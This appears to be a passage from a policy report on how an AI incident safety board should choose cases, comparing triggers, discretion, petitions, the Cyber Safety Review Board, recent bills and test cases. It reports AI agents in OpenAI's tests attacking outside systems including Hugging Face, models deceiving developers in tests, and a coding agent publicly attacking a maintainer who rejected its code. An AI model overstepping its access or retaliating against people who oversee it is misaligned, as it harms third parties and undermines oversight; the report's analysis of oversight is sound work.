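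Another objection is that developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. A test that tempts a model to deceive its developer has succeeded if the model does so, and nobody should have to report a successful test as an accident. The FRONTIER Act therefore excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. The exemption doesn't extend to the bill's other kinds of incident, which seems right. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack the software in the test, not Hugging Face. A board could exempt behaviour that a test was meant to provoke, as long as the behaviour stayed inside the test environment.

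OpenAI's tests also differed from ordinary use. In later experiments, the company found that its model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of risk to customers than it might seem. But developers have to run powerful models without all their safeguards to find out what they can do, and the people whose systems get damaged haven't agreed to take part in the tests.

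Trade secrets are a more manageable problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could submit incident reports confidentially and redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they sent the government a full copy. A safety board could similarly read everything and publish only part of it. It would have to withhold some technical details anyway, because a full account of a break-in could help the next attacker. The board should have the final say on what its report leaves out, because a company with that power could label embarrassing parts confidential.

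The incentive not to look is harder to deal with. If the duty to report begins when a company learns of an incident, a company that monitors its models less will have less to report. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it looked for them. A developer worried about a fine, a lawsuit or an investigation might decide not to search its old records.

A law could require developers to monitor their tests and keep records. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its agents' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so such a requirement is evidently practical for a large developer. A board could then treat unmonitored testing as a hazard and investigate it before an incident occurred. It could also ask developers to search their records whenever a competitor reported a new kind of failure. Anthropic has searched its own records in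 this way voluntarily.

Investigators need the model itself as well as the records. Another bill in Congress would require companies to preserve model weights and other forensic records after certain incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. This requirement would have helped the three reviewers only if they had also had a right to use the model.

Employees could report incidents that their managers would rather not know about. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public, presumably including employees, report a critical safety incident confidentially, but the sponsors' summary mentions no protection for an employee whose company finds out they made a report.

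### Could outside evaluators refer cases?

Outside evaluators could also tell a board about internal incidents if developers gave them regular access. The three reviewers at OpenAI arrived after the break-in and had only six days.

Evaluators who worked inside a company all year could be much more useful to a board. They might hear about something like the late May sighting while one internal team was still trying to understand it. An organisation with staff at several companies might also notice the same failure at each, if its agreements let it compare what it learned.

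The FRONTIER Act offers a template for referrals. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers, and a verifier that concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). That threshold suits an official who can order a company to stop using a model, but it is much too high for a safety board, because the bill uses the same figures for a catastrophic risk as SB 53, and the first signs of trouble at OpenAI fell far below them.

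Evaluators should be free to refer any case to the safety board if they think another developer could learn from it. They would need legal protection, since a confidentiality agreement might otherwise prevent them from telling the board what they had seen. If their access depended on the company's consent, they would also have a reason to hold back, because the company might not invite them back after too many referrals.

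Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem because they work for the government, so a plant's owner can't replace them with someone more agreeable. Ortega notes that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US nuclear regulator stationed at least two of its own staff at every plant. A board could eventually station its own staff at the largest AI developers. Until then, it could accept referrals from outside evaluators as one source among several, and require a company that ended an evaluator's access soon after a referral to explain why.

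## The board's own discretion and outside requests

If outside evaluators could refer cases to a board, the board would still have to decide which to accept. Discretion is the power to open a case that no fixed trigger requires, or to turn a case down. Every board described so far has some discretion. Even the NTSB's aviation office, which must open a file on every accident, decides how much work to put into each.

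### What discretion adds

*Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) describes four large computer failures that hit the United States within six days in November 2026. Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide, the FAA halted departures at every US airport, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at several banks, and the National Security Agency's classified network went down. Officials have not tied any of the failures to hackers.

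A trigger that required an AI system to have caused or contributed to the harm would probably exclude all four. A Microsoft executive said that neither an attack nor AI tools had caused its outage, and the FAA's trouble appeared while a contractor was installing a router. But Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch software flaws, which AI is exposing faster than organisations can safely fix them. If that is right, AI contributed to failures in which no AI system malfunctioned, and few people drafting a list of AI incidents would have thought to include such cases.

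A board with discretion could study the four failures together. Each organisation has explained only its own, and Hanson found no federal account that examines them jointly. Microsoft blamed a defect in a July fix, a surge in traffic, and the loss of nearly 14% of its capacity for an unrelated reason. It can't find out whether the FAA or JPMorgan had also been rushing changes into service. Investigators could ask all four what they had recently changed, why then, and which tests they had skipped.

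Investigators might find no common cause. The explanations published so far don't obviously share one, and four failures in a week could be a coincidence. But two investigators could probably settle the question in a month or two, and they could never start under a recurrence rule that required the failures to have the same apparent cause.

Discretion also lets a board respond to new technology without waiting for a new law. At a House hearing in December 2026, Representative Eric Burlison asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed by then. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports the remark as an argument for caution about new rules. The concern applies equally to a list of triggers written into a statute.

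### What publicity does to the caseload

The same freedom would let a board choose badly, most easily by following the news. Take the hypothetical board that hears of 600 events a year, 60 of them systemic, and can investigate 20. Suppose journalists cover 60 of the 600, and that nine of those (15%) are systemic, compared with 51 of the other 540 (about 9%). Publicity is then a useful clue, but a board that investigated only publicised events could find at most nine of the 60 systemic ones, however carefully it chose.

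A board might also avoid investigating powerful companies, especially if it needed their cooperation, or yield to the officials who control its budget and appointments. A digital safety board in the United States has faced both problems.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021, President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to review serious cyber incidents. It was modeled on the NTSB, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The board got its first members in February 2022 and completed three reviews.

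Hanson reports that the board could take up an incident only on the orders of the president, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) or the secretary of homeland security. It could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

The board's charter referred to "significant cyber incidents", meaning events that jeopardise computer systems or networks and are likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public confidence. That definition doesn't require a hacker, so it could have covered an accidental outage, but the officials never assigned the board one.

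### Why Log4j came before SolarWinds

Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies hid malicious code in an update to widely used software and got into US government agencies. The board instead began with a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a free software component used in a vast number of programs. The flaw had become public in December 2021.

Robert Silvers, who chaired the board, later told the news organisation ProPublica that others had already studied SolarWinds closely and that the board wanted cases where there was more left to learn. This reason is respectable and close to HSSIB's criterion on the potential to drive improvement. Log4j was also a good subject for a safety board, because one flaw had exposed thousands of organisations that had done nothing unusual.

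But there was more to learn about SolarWinds. In 2024, ProPublica reported that a Microsoft employee had warned the company for years about a weakness that the SolarWinds attackers later exploited. An official review might have revealed this in 2022. The episode shows how easily a board can misjudge whether there is more to learn from a case, though it doesn't show that anyone wanted to protect Microsoft. If the board had published its reasons at the time, outsiders could have challenged the decision sooner.

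### What the Microsoft review achieved

In its third review, the board examined Microsoft after hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior US officials in 2023. In its April 2024 report, the board blamed the breach on a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company.

The review also led Microsoft to correct its public account. The hackers had used a stolen digital key to forge logins, and in September 2023 Microsoft published a post explaining how they had probably obtained it. The company later realised that it had no evidence for part of the explanation, but it corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

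Officials with complete discretion had the board investigate Microsoft, one of the government's largest suppliers, and the board reported its findings bluntly. This is decent evidence that discretion doesn't always shield powerful companies. But the review depended on Microsoft's willingness to answer questions, and the board never established how the hackers got the key.

### Complaints about how officials chose

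Witnesses at a January 2024 Senate hearing on the Cyber Safety Review Board wanted clearer rules for choosing cases (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, said the lack of transparency about how the board selected investigations could reduce trust in its impartiality. She also objected that its members served part-time while holding full-time jobs in government and industry. If the NTSB worked the same way, she said, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer would investigate plane crashes.

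John Miller represented a trade group of 80 technology companies, some of which worried that members might use the board against competitors. He too asked for public criteria, which he wanted the government to develop with industry. A critic of the board and a lobbyist for the companies it might investigate therefore agreed on this, and both had reason to fear that the board could choose cases without explaining why.

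Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, distinguished a board's freedom to reach its own conclusions from its freedom to choose its subjects, and he thought lawmakers could deal with each separately. He recommended public criteria and regular reviews of the cases the board had chosen. He also warned that the board added less when it duplicated other people's work, such as research on particular attackers. That seems a fair criticism of its second review, of the criminal group Lapsus$.

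### How the board ended

In January 2025, as President Donald Trump's second term began, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members, saying it was cutting costs. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked operation that had broken into US telephone networks. Warner and three other Democratic senators wrote that the review "was effectively terminated on January 20, 2025". By November 2026 the department had not announced new members.

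DHS had earlier asked Congress to establish the board in law. Its proposal, *A Bill To establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have kept the board inside the department. Without such a law, officials could end an investigation by removing everyone working on it.

Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, was among those who wanted changes before the board returned. He complained that nothing held members accountable for conflicts of interest. That concern is legitimate and was a reason to replace conflicted members, but it doesn't explain why nobody finished the Salt Typhoon review.

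### The bills of autumn 2026

On 17 November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell (Republican) and Ritchie Torres (Democrat) introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. Its official title describes a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA that would "determine root causes and develop recommendations to prevent similar incidents". *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers the bill and proposals for safeguards on the government's own AI agents. Silvers, the old board's chair, says the bill would make reviews mandatory.

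The title states the board's purpose and where it would be housed, but not who would choose the cases, what test they would apply or what evidence they could demand. Those provisions would determine how much the new board could improve on the old one. If CISA's director chose the cases, for example, the board would have trouble examining CISA itself. CISA sets deadlines for federal agencies to patch certain flaws, and a board investigating whether hurried patches cause outages might well have to consider whether those deadlines are too short.

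A separate bill from Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, answers more of these questions. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with these features:

- five members, whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm, with no more than three from one party
- five-year terms
- the power to subpoena witnesses
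- a staff of engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists
- no role in assigning fault or liability.

The board could review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also investigate near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain, and gaps in federal oversight. This list is better than "serious incidents" because only the first item requires a completed attack.

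The scope is narrower than it looks. Hugging Face is not a federal system, so the July 2026 break-in would qualify only if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure or the board investigated the supply chain instead. A chatbot that damaged its users' mental health would fall outside the scope of a board concerned with hacking. Five-year terms protect members only if the president can't dismiss them early.

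Both bills went to committee. Each will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

### A duty wider than the budget

Congress could try to remove a board's discretion by requiring it to investigate every serious case. It did roughly that in 1990, when it created the US Chemical Safety Board. The law requires the board to investigate, or have someone else investigate, any accidental release of hazardous chemicals that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial property damage.

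Since 2020, companies have had to report such releases to the board within eight hours. By January 2025 the board had received about 460 reports, or roughly 95 a year. It typically opens fewer than ten investigations a year, so around nine in ten events that meet the legal test never get a full investigation. GAO had already pointed out in 2008 that the board investigated fewer releases than its duty required.

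The board therefore chooses its cases much as it would if the law said "may". Some of its choices have been very productive. Its investigation of the Texas City explosion, for example, led BP to set up the Baker panel. But a law that requires a board to investigate everything gives it no criteria for deciding what to leave out.

Even if the board can't afford to investigate every qualifying event, the duty to do so is useful. Anyone can compare the number of qualifying events with the number of investigations, and the board can show Congress that comparison when it asks for money. The duty also gives the board a reason to do something about the events it doesn't investigate. In 2025, the Chemical Safety Board began publishing short summaries of incidents that companies had reported to it, which is a cheap way to keep a public record of them.

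### Asking the government to investigate OpenAI

Outsiders can also try to influence the choice. On 30 July 2026, 14 people who work on AI policy and safety asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led the group. According to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, the group wanted the investigation to establish how the breach happened, whether safeguards and reporting were adequate, and how to prevent another.

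One signatory, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen, separately asked Congress the same day for hearings and all the relevant incident reports, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026). He particularly wanted to know what happened between Hugging Face repelling the attack and OpenAI discovering it. That is a good question for a safety investigator because it concerns why OpenAI's monitoring failed.

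The administration does not appear to have replied publicly to the coalition. It had no obvious body to assign the review to, since the Cyber Safety Review Board had no members. When Senator Ron Wyden asked in July 2023 for that board to examine the intrusion at Microsoft, the government announced the review about two weeks later. Wyden's position as a senator may explain some of the difference, but having a working board at least made it easy for officials to agree to his request.

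The main weakness of outside requests is that they will usually concern failures that have already been publicised. Anthropic disclosed its own three break-ins on the day the coalition sent its letter, as MeriTalk reported. Nobody outside the company could have asked for an investigation of those cases a day earlier, because nobody outside knew about them. Outside requests can still be useful if they raise a question that the company has avoided, as Branch's did.

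Congress may now open its own investigations. Johnson reports that at the December hearing, House Democrats promised inquiries into AI companies starting in January. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours using existing law, told the committee that people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the tests. He wanted the law to hold them responsible if they had been careless. A safety board could start from the same facts and ask why each decision had seemed reasonable to the person who made it. If a committee were demanding to know who was to blame at the same time, employees would probably be less candid with the board.

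### Orders from a minister

Part 4 of the Health and Care Act 2022, *The Health Services Safety Investigations Body*, lets HSSIB decide which incidents to investigate, but section 111 allows England's health secretary to direct it to investigate a particular incident or class of incidents. The direction must be in writing and can set a date for the final report.

There is a reasonable case for giving ministers this power. They answer to Parliament, and investigators may overlook a problem that patients have been complaining about for years. In June 2023, for example, the health secretary announced that HSSIB would examine mental health wards, a subject its own criteria could easily have justified.

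The power also has drawbacks. Three ministerial directions would have taken up nearly a fifth of HSSIB's latest annual caseload of 16. A minister under pressure from the newspapers is likely to choose a case that is already famous, and a deadline could force investigators to stop before they understand it.

Section 111 gives the minister no power to forbid an investigation. This makes it much safer than the arrangement for the Cyber Safety Review Board, where officials controlled the whole list of reviews. An AI board could accept ministerial directions on similar terms if the law required the minister to publish each one, limited their number and provided funding for the extra work.

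### Safeguards on the choice

Legislators could allow the board discretion but add safeguards that make it harder to abuse. Some of these already exist elsewhere, and others would be new to safety boards.

| Safeguard | Current status |
|---|---|
| Published criteria | Compulsory for HSSIB |
| Written reasons for refusing a case | Optional for HSSIB; compulsory for the US car safety regulator when it refuses a petition |
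| A right to petition for an investigation | Exists at the US car safety regulator |
| Capacity reserved for unpublicised cases | An idea that none of the boards described here has adopted |
| A random draw among reports | An idea for safety boards, though tax and public spending auditors use it |

Section 112 of the English Act requires HSSIB to publish its criteria. HSSIB must consult the health secretary and anyone else it considers appropriate, review the criteria within three years, and then review them at least every five years. Outsiders can check a board's decisions against published criteria, but criteria as loose as HSSIB's grades don't constrain a board much. An AI board would also need to review its criteria more often, because AI changes a lot in five years.

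Written reasons would show how a board had applied its criteria. Under section 111, HSSIB must publish its reasons if it abandons an investigation. If it refuses to start one, it may notify the people it thinks have an interest and may give them its reasons, but it doesn't have to do either. This seems the wrong way round, because an investigation that has begun is already public, while a refusal can go unnoticed.

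Explaining every refusal would be manageable if the reasons were short. At half an hour each, 580 refusals would take one person about eight weeks a year. A worse problem than the workload is that staff might paste the same sentence into every refusal. They could avoid this by recording what they believed caused the failure and what would change their minds. If the same failure happened again, anyone could see that the board had turned down the first case and why. The board could leave company names out of the published version, since a report may be mistaken.

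A right to petition would oblige the board to answer requests like the coalition's. US law already lets anyone petition the car safety regulator to open a defect investigation. The regulator must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses. In January 2021 it refused a petition about sudden acceleration in Tesla cars, but the refusal was still informative because the regulator had concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

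Petitions favour people with lawyers and time, and a company could use them to harass a competitor. Answering 600 petitions at a day each would occupy nearly three full-time staff for a year. A board could reduce the burden by treating identical petitions as one and requiring each petitioner to identify a safety question that an investigation might answer. It should ignore the number of signatures, which would be another measure of publicity.

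To limit the influence of publicity, the hypothetical board could reserve five of its 20 investigations for events that no news outlet had covered when the notification arrived. This would prevent one famous case from occupying all the staff, and staff could cite the rule when politicians asked why they were studying something obscure. The late May sighting at OpenAI might also have been investigated under this rule, if anyone had reported it.

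However, a fixed share is arbitrary. In a year with several grave and well-known failures, the board might have to put off a valuable case to fill its quota with a dull one. Staff could also meet the quota with easy cases. Letting the board release the reserved places late in the year would be sensible, as long as it published the reason.

Of these safeguards, only a random draw doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Brazil's federal auditors have used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to inspect, which makes it difficult for a mayor to claim persecution or arrange an exemption. If an AI board drew reports at random, any given report from a large developer would be as likely to be chosen as one from a small developer.

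Choosing cases for full investigation by random draw would be wasteful. Only a tenth of the hypothetical board's events are systemic, so five random investigations a year would find one useful case every two years on average. A random draw is much better for checking the cases the board has refused. The US tax authority similarly audits a random sample of returns to learn what its usual selection misses.

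Suppose the board's 20 chosen cases include 12 systemic ones. The 580 it turned down then include the other 48, or about 8%. If staff drew 30 of the refused cases at random and spent a week on each, they could expect to find two or three systemic ones, and would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one. They could also compare the rates in the two groups to see whether the board chooses better than chance. With 60% of the chosen cases systemic and only 8% of the refused ones, it would be doing much better, whereas similar rates would mean that staff might as well pick cases at random.

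A week may be too short to recognise a systemic cause, so the check would probably make the board look better than it is. It also covers only reported events.

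## Which triggers catch systemic failures: a comparison on the same cases

A fair way to compare triggers is to apply them all to the same incidents. Gomez and colleagues did something close to this in April 2026, when they wrote an eight-question procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried it on ten incidents. As far as they knew, nobody had tested such criteria on real AI cases before.

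### Eight questions in order

Each incident ends with one of three verdicts. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no other country has to act. Staff work through the questions from the top:

1. Did AI help cause the incident? If not, discard it.
2. Does the system belong to a field that the law excludes, such as defence? If so, discard it.
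3. Did an AI system give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take the weights of a dangerous model, or has a developer lost the ability to control a system? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? If so, judge the harm of the whole group. "Recent" means within about 30 days for a technical cause, 60 for a contextual one and 90 for a capability that appears in different models.
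5. Has any one kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has the incident harmed people in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that one country can't contain? If so, escalate.
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Did it nearly cause harm of level 4 or 5, through a failure that could also affect other developers or countries? If so, issue an alert. If not, discard it.

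The table gives the verdicts and the question that settled each one, according to the paper's detailed results.

| Incident | Verdict | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | 5, severity |
| Grok users make sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | 6, cross-border harm |
| Researchers find Moltbook's database exposed | Alert | 8, near miss |
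| Chatbots contribute to psychological harm | Escalate | 6, cross-border harm |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a person who rejected its code | Alert | 8, near miss |
| Police in India stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard | 1, AI's role |
| Israel's military uses AI to pick targets in Gaza | Discard | 2, scope |
| OpenAI allegedly doesn't warn police before a school shooting | Discard | 1, AI's role |
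| Russian military intelligence runs a campaign of fake news | Escalate | 5, severity |
| A Russian network plants propaganda for AI models to train on | Escalate | 5, severity |

That makes five escalations, two alerts and three discards, which matches the paper's own count.

### What each question caught and missed

Two incidents failed the first question. The man accused in the ricin case was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence shows that he used AI. But the procedure allows staff to keep an incident provisionally when they are unsure about AI's role, so discarding this one seems premature. Gomez and colleagues raise the idea of a "hold for investigation" status for such cases.

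Before the school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity, but it didn't alert the police because the case fell below its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. According to published information, ChatGPT didn't cause the danger, though it might have helped someone detect it. A safety board would probably still want to examine the case, because a company received a warning and didn't pass it on, and other developers have to set similar thresholds.

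The second question removed what would have been the most severe of the ten incidents, the Israeli military's reported use of two AI systems to choose targets with very little human review. The military disputes this account. The paper is inconsistent about the question, since one version of it follows the exclusions in existing law and another excludes no field. Gomez and colleagues suggest referring such cases elsewhere instead of dropping them.

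Question 3 didn't decide any case. A summary in the paper lists the espionage campaign as triggering immediate escalation, but in the detailed results the campaign doesn't trigger question 3, because Anthropic never lost control of its model, and it escalates on severity instead. The test therefore offers little evidence about question 3, the trigger meant for the worst dangers. Question 3 would have led to immediate escalation in a hypothetical version of the ricin plot in which an AI system had definitely helped.

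Grouping incidents at question 4 made more difference, since four of the five escalated cases were judged as groups. The weakness is that the procedure cannot reopen a time window once it has closed, and analysts connected the Russian incidents months or years after they happened.

The severity trigger caught the espionage and the Russian campaigns but missed the Grok images, which the detailed results put at only level 3 even as a group. The paper gives conflicting severity ratings for the chatbot harm. It says both cases escalated because they crossed borders, and it calls the severity question "essentially non-functional" for harms of this kind.

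This is awkward for anyone adapting the procedure for a national board, which has no particular reason to ask about borders. If the board dropped only questions 6 and 7, the Grok images would go on to question 8 and fail it, because the harm had already happened and so wasn't a near miss. The board would then discard a case that led regulators in twelve jurisdictions to open investigations.

The near-miss question produced both alerts. In the less familiar case, an AI coding agent researched a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, then published a personal attack accusing the maintainer of bias. The harm to one person was modest, but many agents retaliating against the people who oversee them could do much more harm.

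### When definitions or data are missing

Gomez and colleagues conclude that a trigger fails if the definitions and data it depends on don't exist. Psychological harm from chatbots has neither an agreed definition nor shared data, and rewording the trigger wouldn't supply them. They also think missing definitions influence which triggers people write, because setting a threshold for deaths or property damage is much easier than setting one for manipulation.

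Their interim remedy is to base triggers on what developers can observe, such as model behavior, instead of on harm they can't see. A board with legal powers could also demand some of the missing data. It would need those powers during triage, however, because data it gets only after opening a case can't help it decide whether to open that case.

The test used only ten incidents, too few to estimate a success rate, and Gomez and colleagues picked them to cover high-risk fields and awkward cases. None were routine failures, so the test can't show how many useless cases would get through. The same team wrote the questions, chose the incidents and judged the answers, and accepts that other people might judge them differently.

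The procedure also has a different purpose from a safety board's trigger. Under it, a failure that one country can handle alone should often be discarded, even if other developers could learn a lot from it.

### An exposed database

Moltbook, the platform for AI agents, is a useful test case because very little harm occurred. In January 2026, researchers at Wiz, a security company, got into its database and found thousands of private messages, along with email addresses and access tokens. They could also read and change agents' accounts, some of which had permission to handle money. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from them.

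A board with a severity trigger would ignore this, but one with a near-miss trigger could open a case based on outside researchers' accounts, without waiting for a report from Moltbook.

Nobody has publicly established whether anyone else found the database before Wiz did. The label "near miss" is therefore provisional until someone checks the access logs, which Moltbook holds.

It is also debatable whether this was an AI incident. Leaving a database exposed is an ordinary security mistake, and Gomez and colleagues had only low to medium confidence that AI was a cause. But the agents made the mistake more dangerous, because an intruder could have impersonated them and used their permissions. A board that investigated only AI malfunctions would have to reject the case.

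### A sepsis warning that missed most sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In a 2021 study, researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 of the stays, and only about 12% of those involved sepsis.

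Hospital staff have very little to report when an alert is missing. A doctor treating someone for sepsis has no obvious reason to check whether the software flagged the patient an hour earlier, and if the patient dies, staff can attribute the death to the infection. Someone had to compare thousands of scores with patients' diagnoses to find the failure.

Epic's own tests had produced much better results. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The choice of definition can hide a failure even when nobody is trying to conceal it.

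Later tests found the same problem elsewhere. Such models are often judged by the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined the outside tests and got 65%. *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

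Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version scored between 82% and 92% on the same measure and beat the original at every site.

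False alarms are still a problem. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* counted each prediction separately and found about 24 false alerts for every true one.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues. A safety board could have sent a recommendation to every hospital using the model and published their replies, though it couldn't have forced anyone to switch.

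### Six cases under five triggers

The two tables below apply the triggers from earlier sections to six cases. The entries are this report's own analysis, and other people could reasonably fill in some of them differently. The triggers work as follows:

- Severity requires a death, a serious injury or illness, or a very large loss, with AI as a plausible cause.
- A near miss is an event that could credibly have ended in such harm.
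- A new failure is one that resembles nothing in the files and could do grave harm.
- Recurrence means the same behaviour at least twice in six months.
- An internal incident qualifies if an agent reaches a system that its developer meant to keep it from.

| Case | Severity | Near miss | New failure | Recurrence | Internal incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
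| Grok images | No | No | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Chatbots and psychological harm | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Waymo and school buses | No | Yes | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Moltbook database | No | Yes | Arguable | No | No |
| Epic sepsis model | No | Only in theory | No | Yes, once someone checked | No |

The second table shows which trigger could have opened each case first.

| Case | First clear trigger | When | Whose information |
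|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Internal incident | Late May 2026 | OpenAI's staff |
| Grok images | Recurrence | January 2026 | Anyone using X |
| Chatbots and psychological harm | Severity, for individual deaths | 2025 | Families, doctors and courts |
| Waymo and school buses | Near miss | September 2025 | Waymo and the buses' cameras |
| Moltbook database | Near miss | January 2026 | Outside security researchers |
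| Epic sepsis model | Recurrence | 2021 | Researchers with hospital records |

Severity clearly applies to only one of the six cases. In that case, it would lead a board to individual deaths, in which the chatbot's role is hard to prove, and not directly to the roughly 500,000 people a week who show signs of risk. Grok also gets a "no" because of the severity test, but that result reflects how the test defines severity more than how serious the images were.

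Recurrence and near misses together cover all six cases, but this overstates how useful they are. The recurrence trigger is always met for chatbots and Grok, so it doesn't help a board decide when to investigate. For the sepsis model, recurrence was useful only after university researchers had done much of an investigator's work. A board that used its discretion could have started years earlier, on the grounds that hundreds of hospitals were relying on a model whose accuracy few outsiders had checked.

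The internal trigger applies to only one case, but it would have applied there in late May, about a month earlier than the recurrence trigger. Recurrence would have applied only on 27 June, when staff saw agents using the message board again. On either date, a board would have known about the case only if OpenAI had told it.

Who holds the information a trigger needs matters about as much as how the trigger is worded. Only the Grok images were visible to everyone, and even then only the company knew how many requests its software had refused and what its safety staff had said before the launch. A trigger that depends on a developer's records will rarely work unless the developer has a duty to report or the board has a right to inspect.

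The comparison can't show how often each trigger would start an investigation that finds no wider problem, because all six cases were already known to involve one. All six cases are also public.

### What the news leaves out

The main AI incident databases draw most of their entries from the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that they have no investigators like aviation's, and cites critics who say that press reports contain too little detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. Such a database can also miss failures like the sepsis model's, because journalists would have had almost nothing to write about before researchers published their test.

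Editors and journalists choose what to cover, and an analysis by the AI Incident Database lists political bias, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes among the possible influences on their choices. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compares coverage of AI risks by country and political leaning, describes news as a useful but biased record of how AI affects society.

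Media attention also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted media reports into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and others declined. A theme may decline because the harm is becoming rarer or because editors have lost interest, and coverage alone can't show which. Gomez and colleagues mention that reports of discrimination by AI fell in 2025, although there was no evidence that the problem had improved.

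The overall trend in AI incidents depends on the measure. The OECD says they seem to be getting more media attention but have shrunk as a share of all AI news. Its monitor goes through more than 150,000 articles a day, and Gomez and colleagues warn that it favours English-language outlets.

Suppose there are 100 systemic failures in a year, of which 20 cause dramatic harm and 80 cause quiet harm. If journalists cover half of the dramatic ones and 5% of the quiet ones, a database built from the news will contain ten dramatic failures and four quiet ones. Quiet failures make up 80% of the total but only 29% of the database. No trigger applied to the database can correct this, because the other 76 quiet failures aren't in it.

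The bias affects some triggers more than others. A death is fairly likely to reach the news, so the severity trigger is affected least. The near-miss trigger is affected more, partly because the AI Incident Database deliberately leaves out vulnerabilities that haven't led to harm. Recurrence is hard to detect because more than a third of recent incidents can't be linked to a known developer, according to a figure that Gomez and colleagues cite. Staff comparing two of those incidents wouldn't be able to tell whether the same model was involved.

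Database editors also decide how to count incidents. If ten chatbots repeat the same Russian propaganda, an editor can record ten incidents or one incident with ten variants. A recurrence rule would apply in the first case but might not in the second, even though the chatbots did the same thing in both.

### Ten investigations from 1,000 notifications

The last comparison uses invented figures for a hypothetical board that receives 1,000 notifications a year and can fully investigate ten. Of the 1,000, 100 have a systemic cause. Staff merge duplicate reports, then put each notification in one group based on its most striking feature.

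| Group | Notifications | With a systemic cause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Serious near miss | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Same failure at several deployers | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Internal incident | 30 | 12 | 40% |
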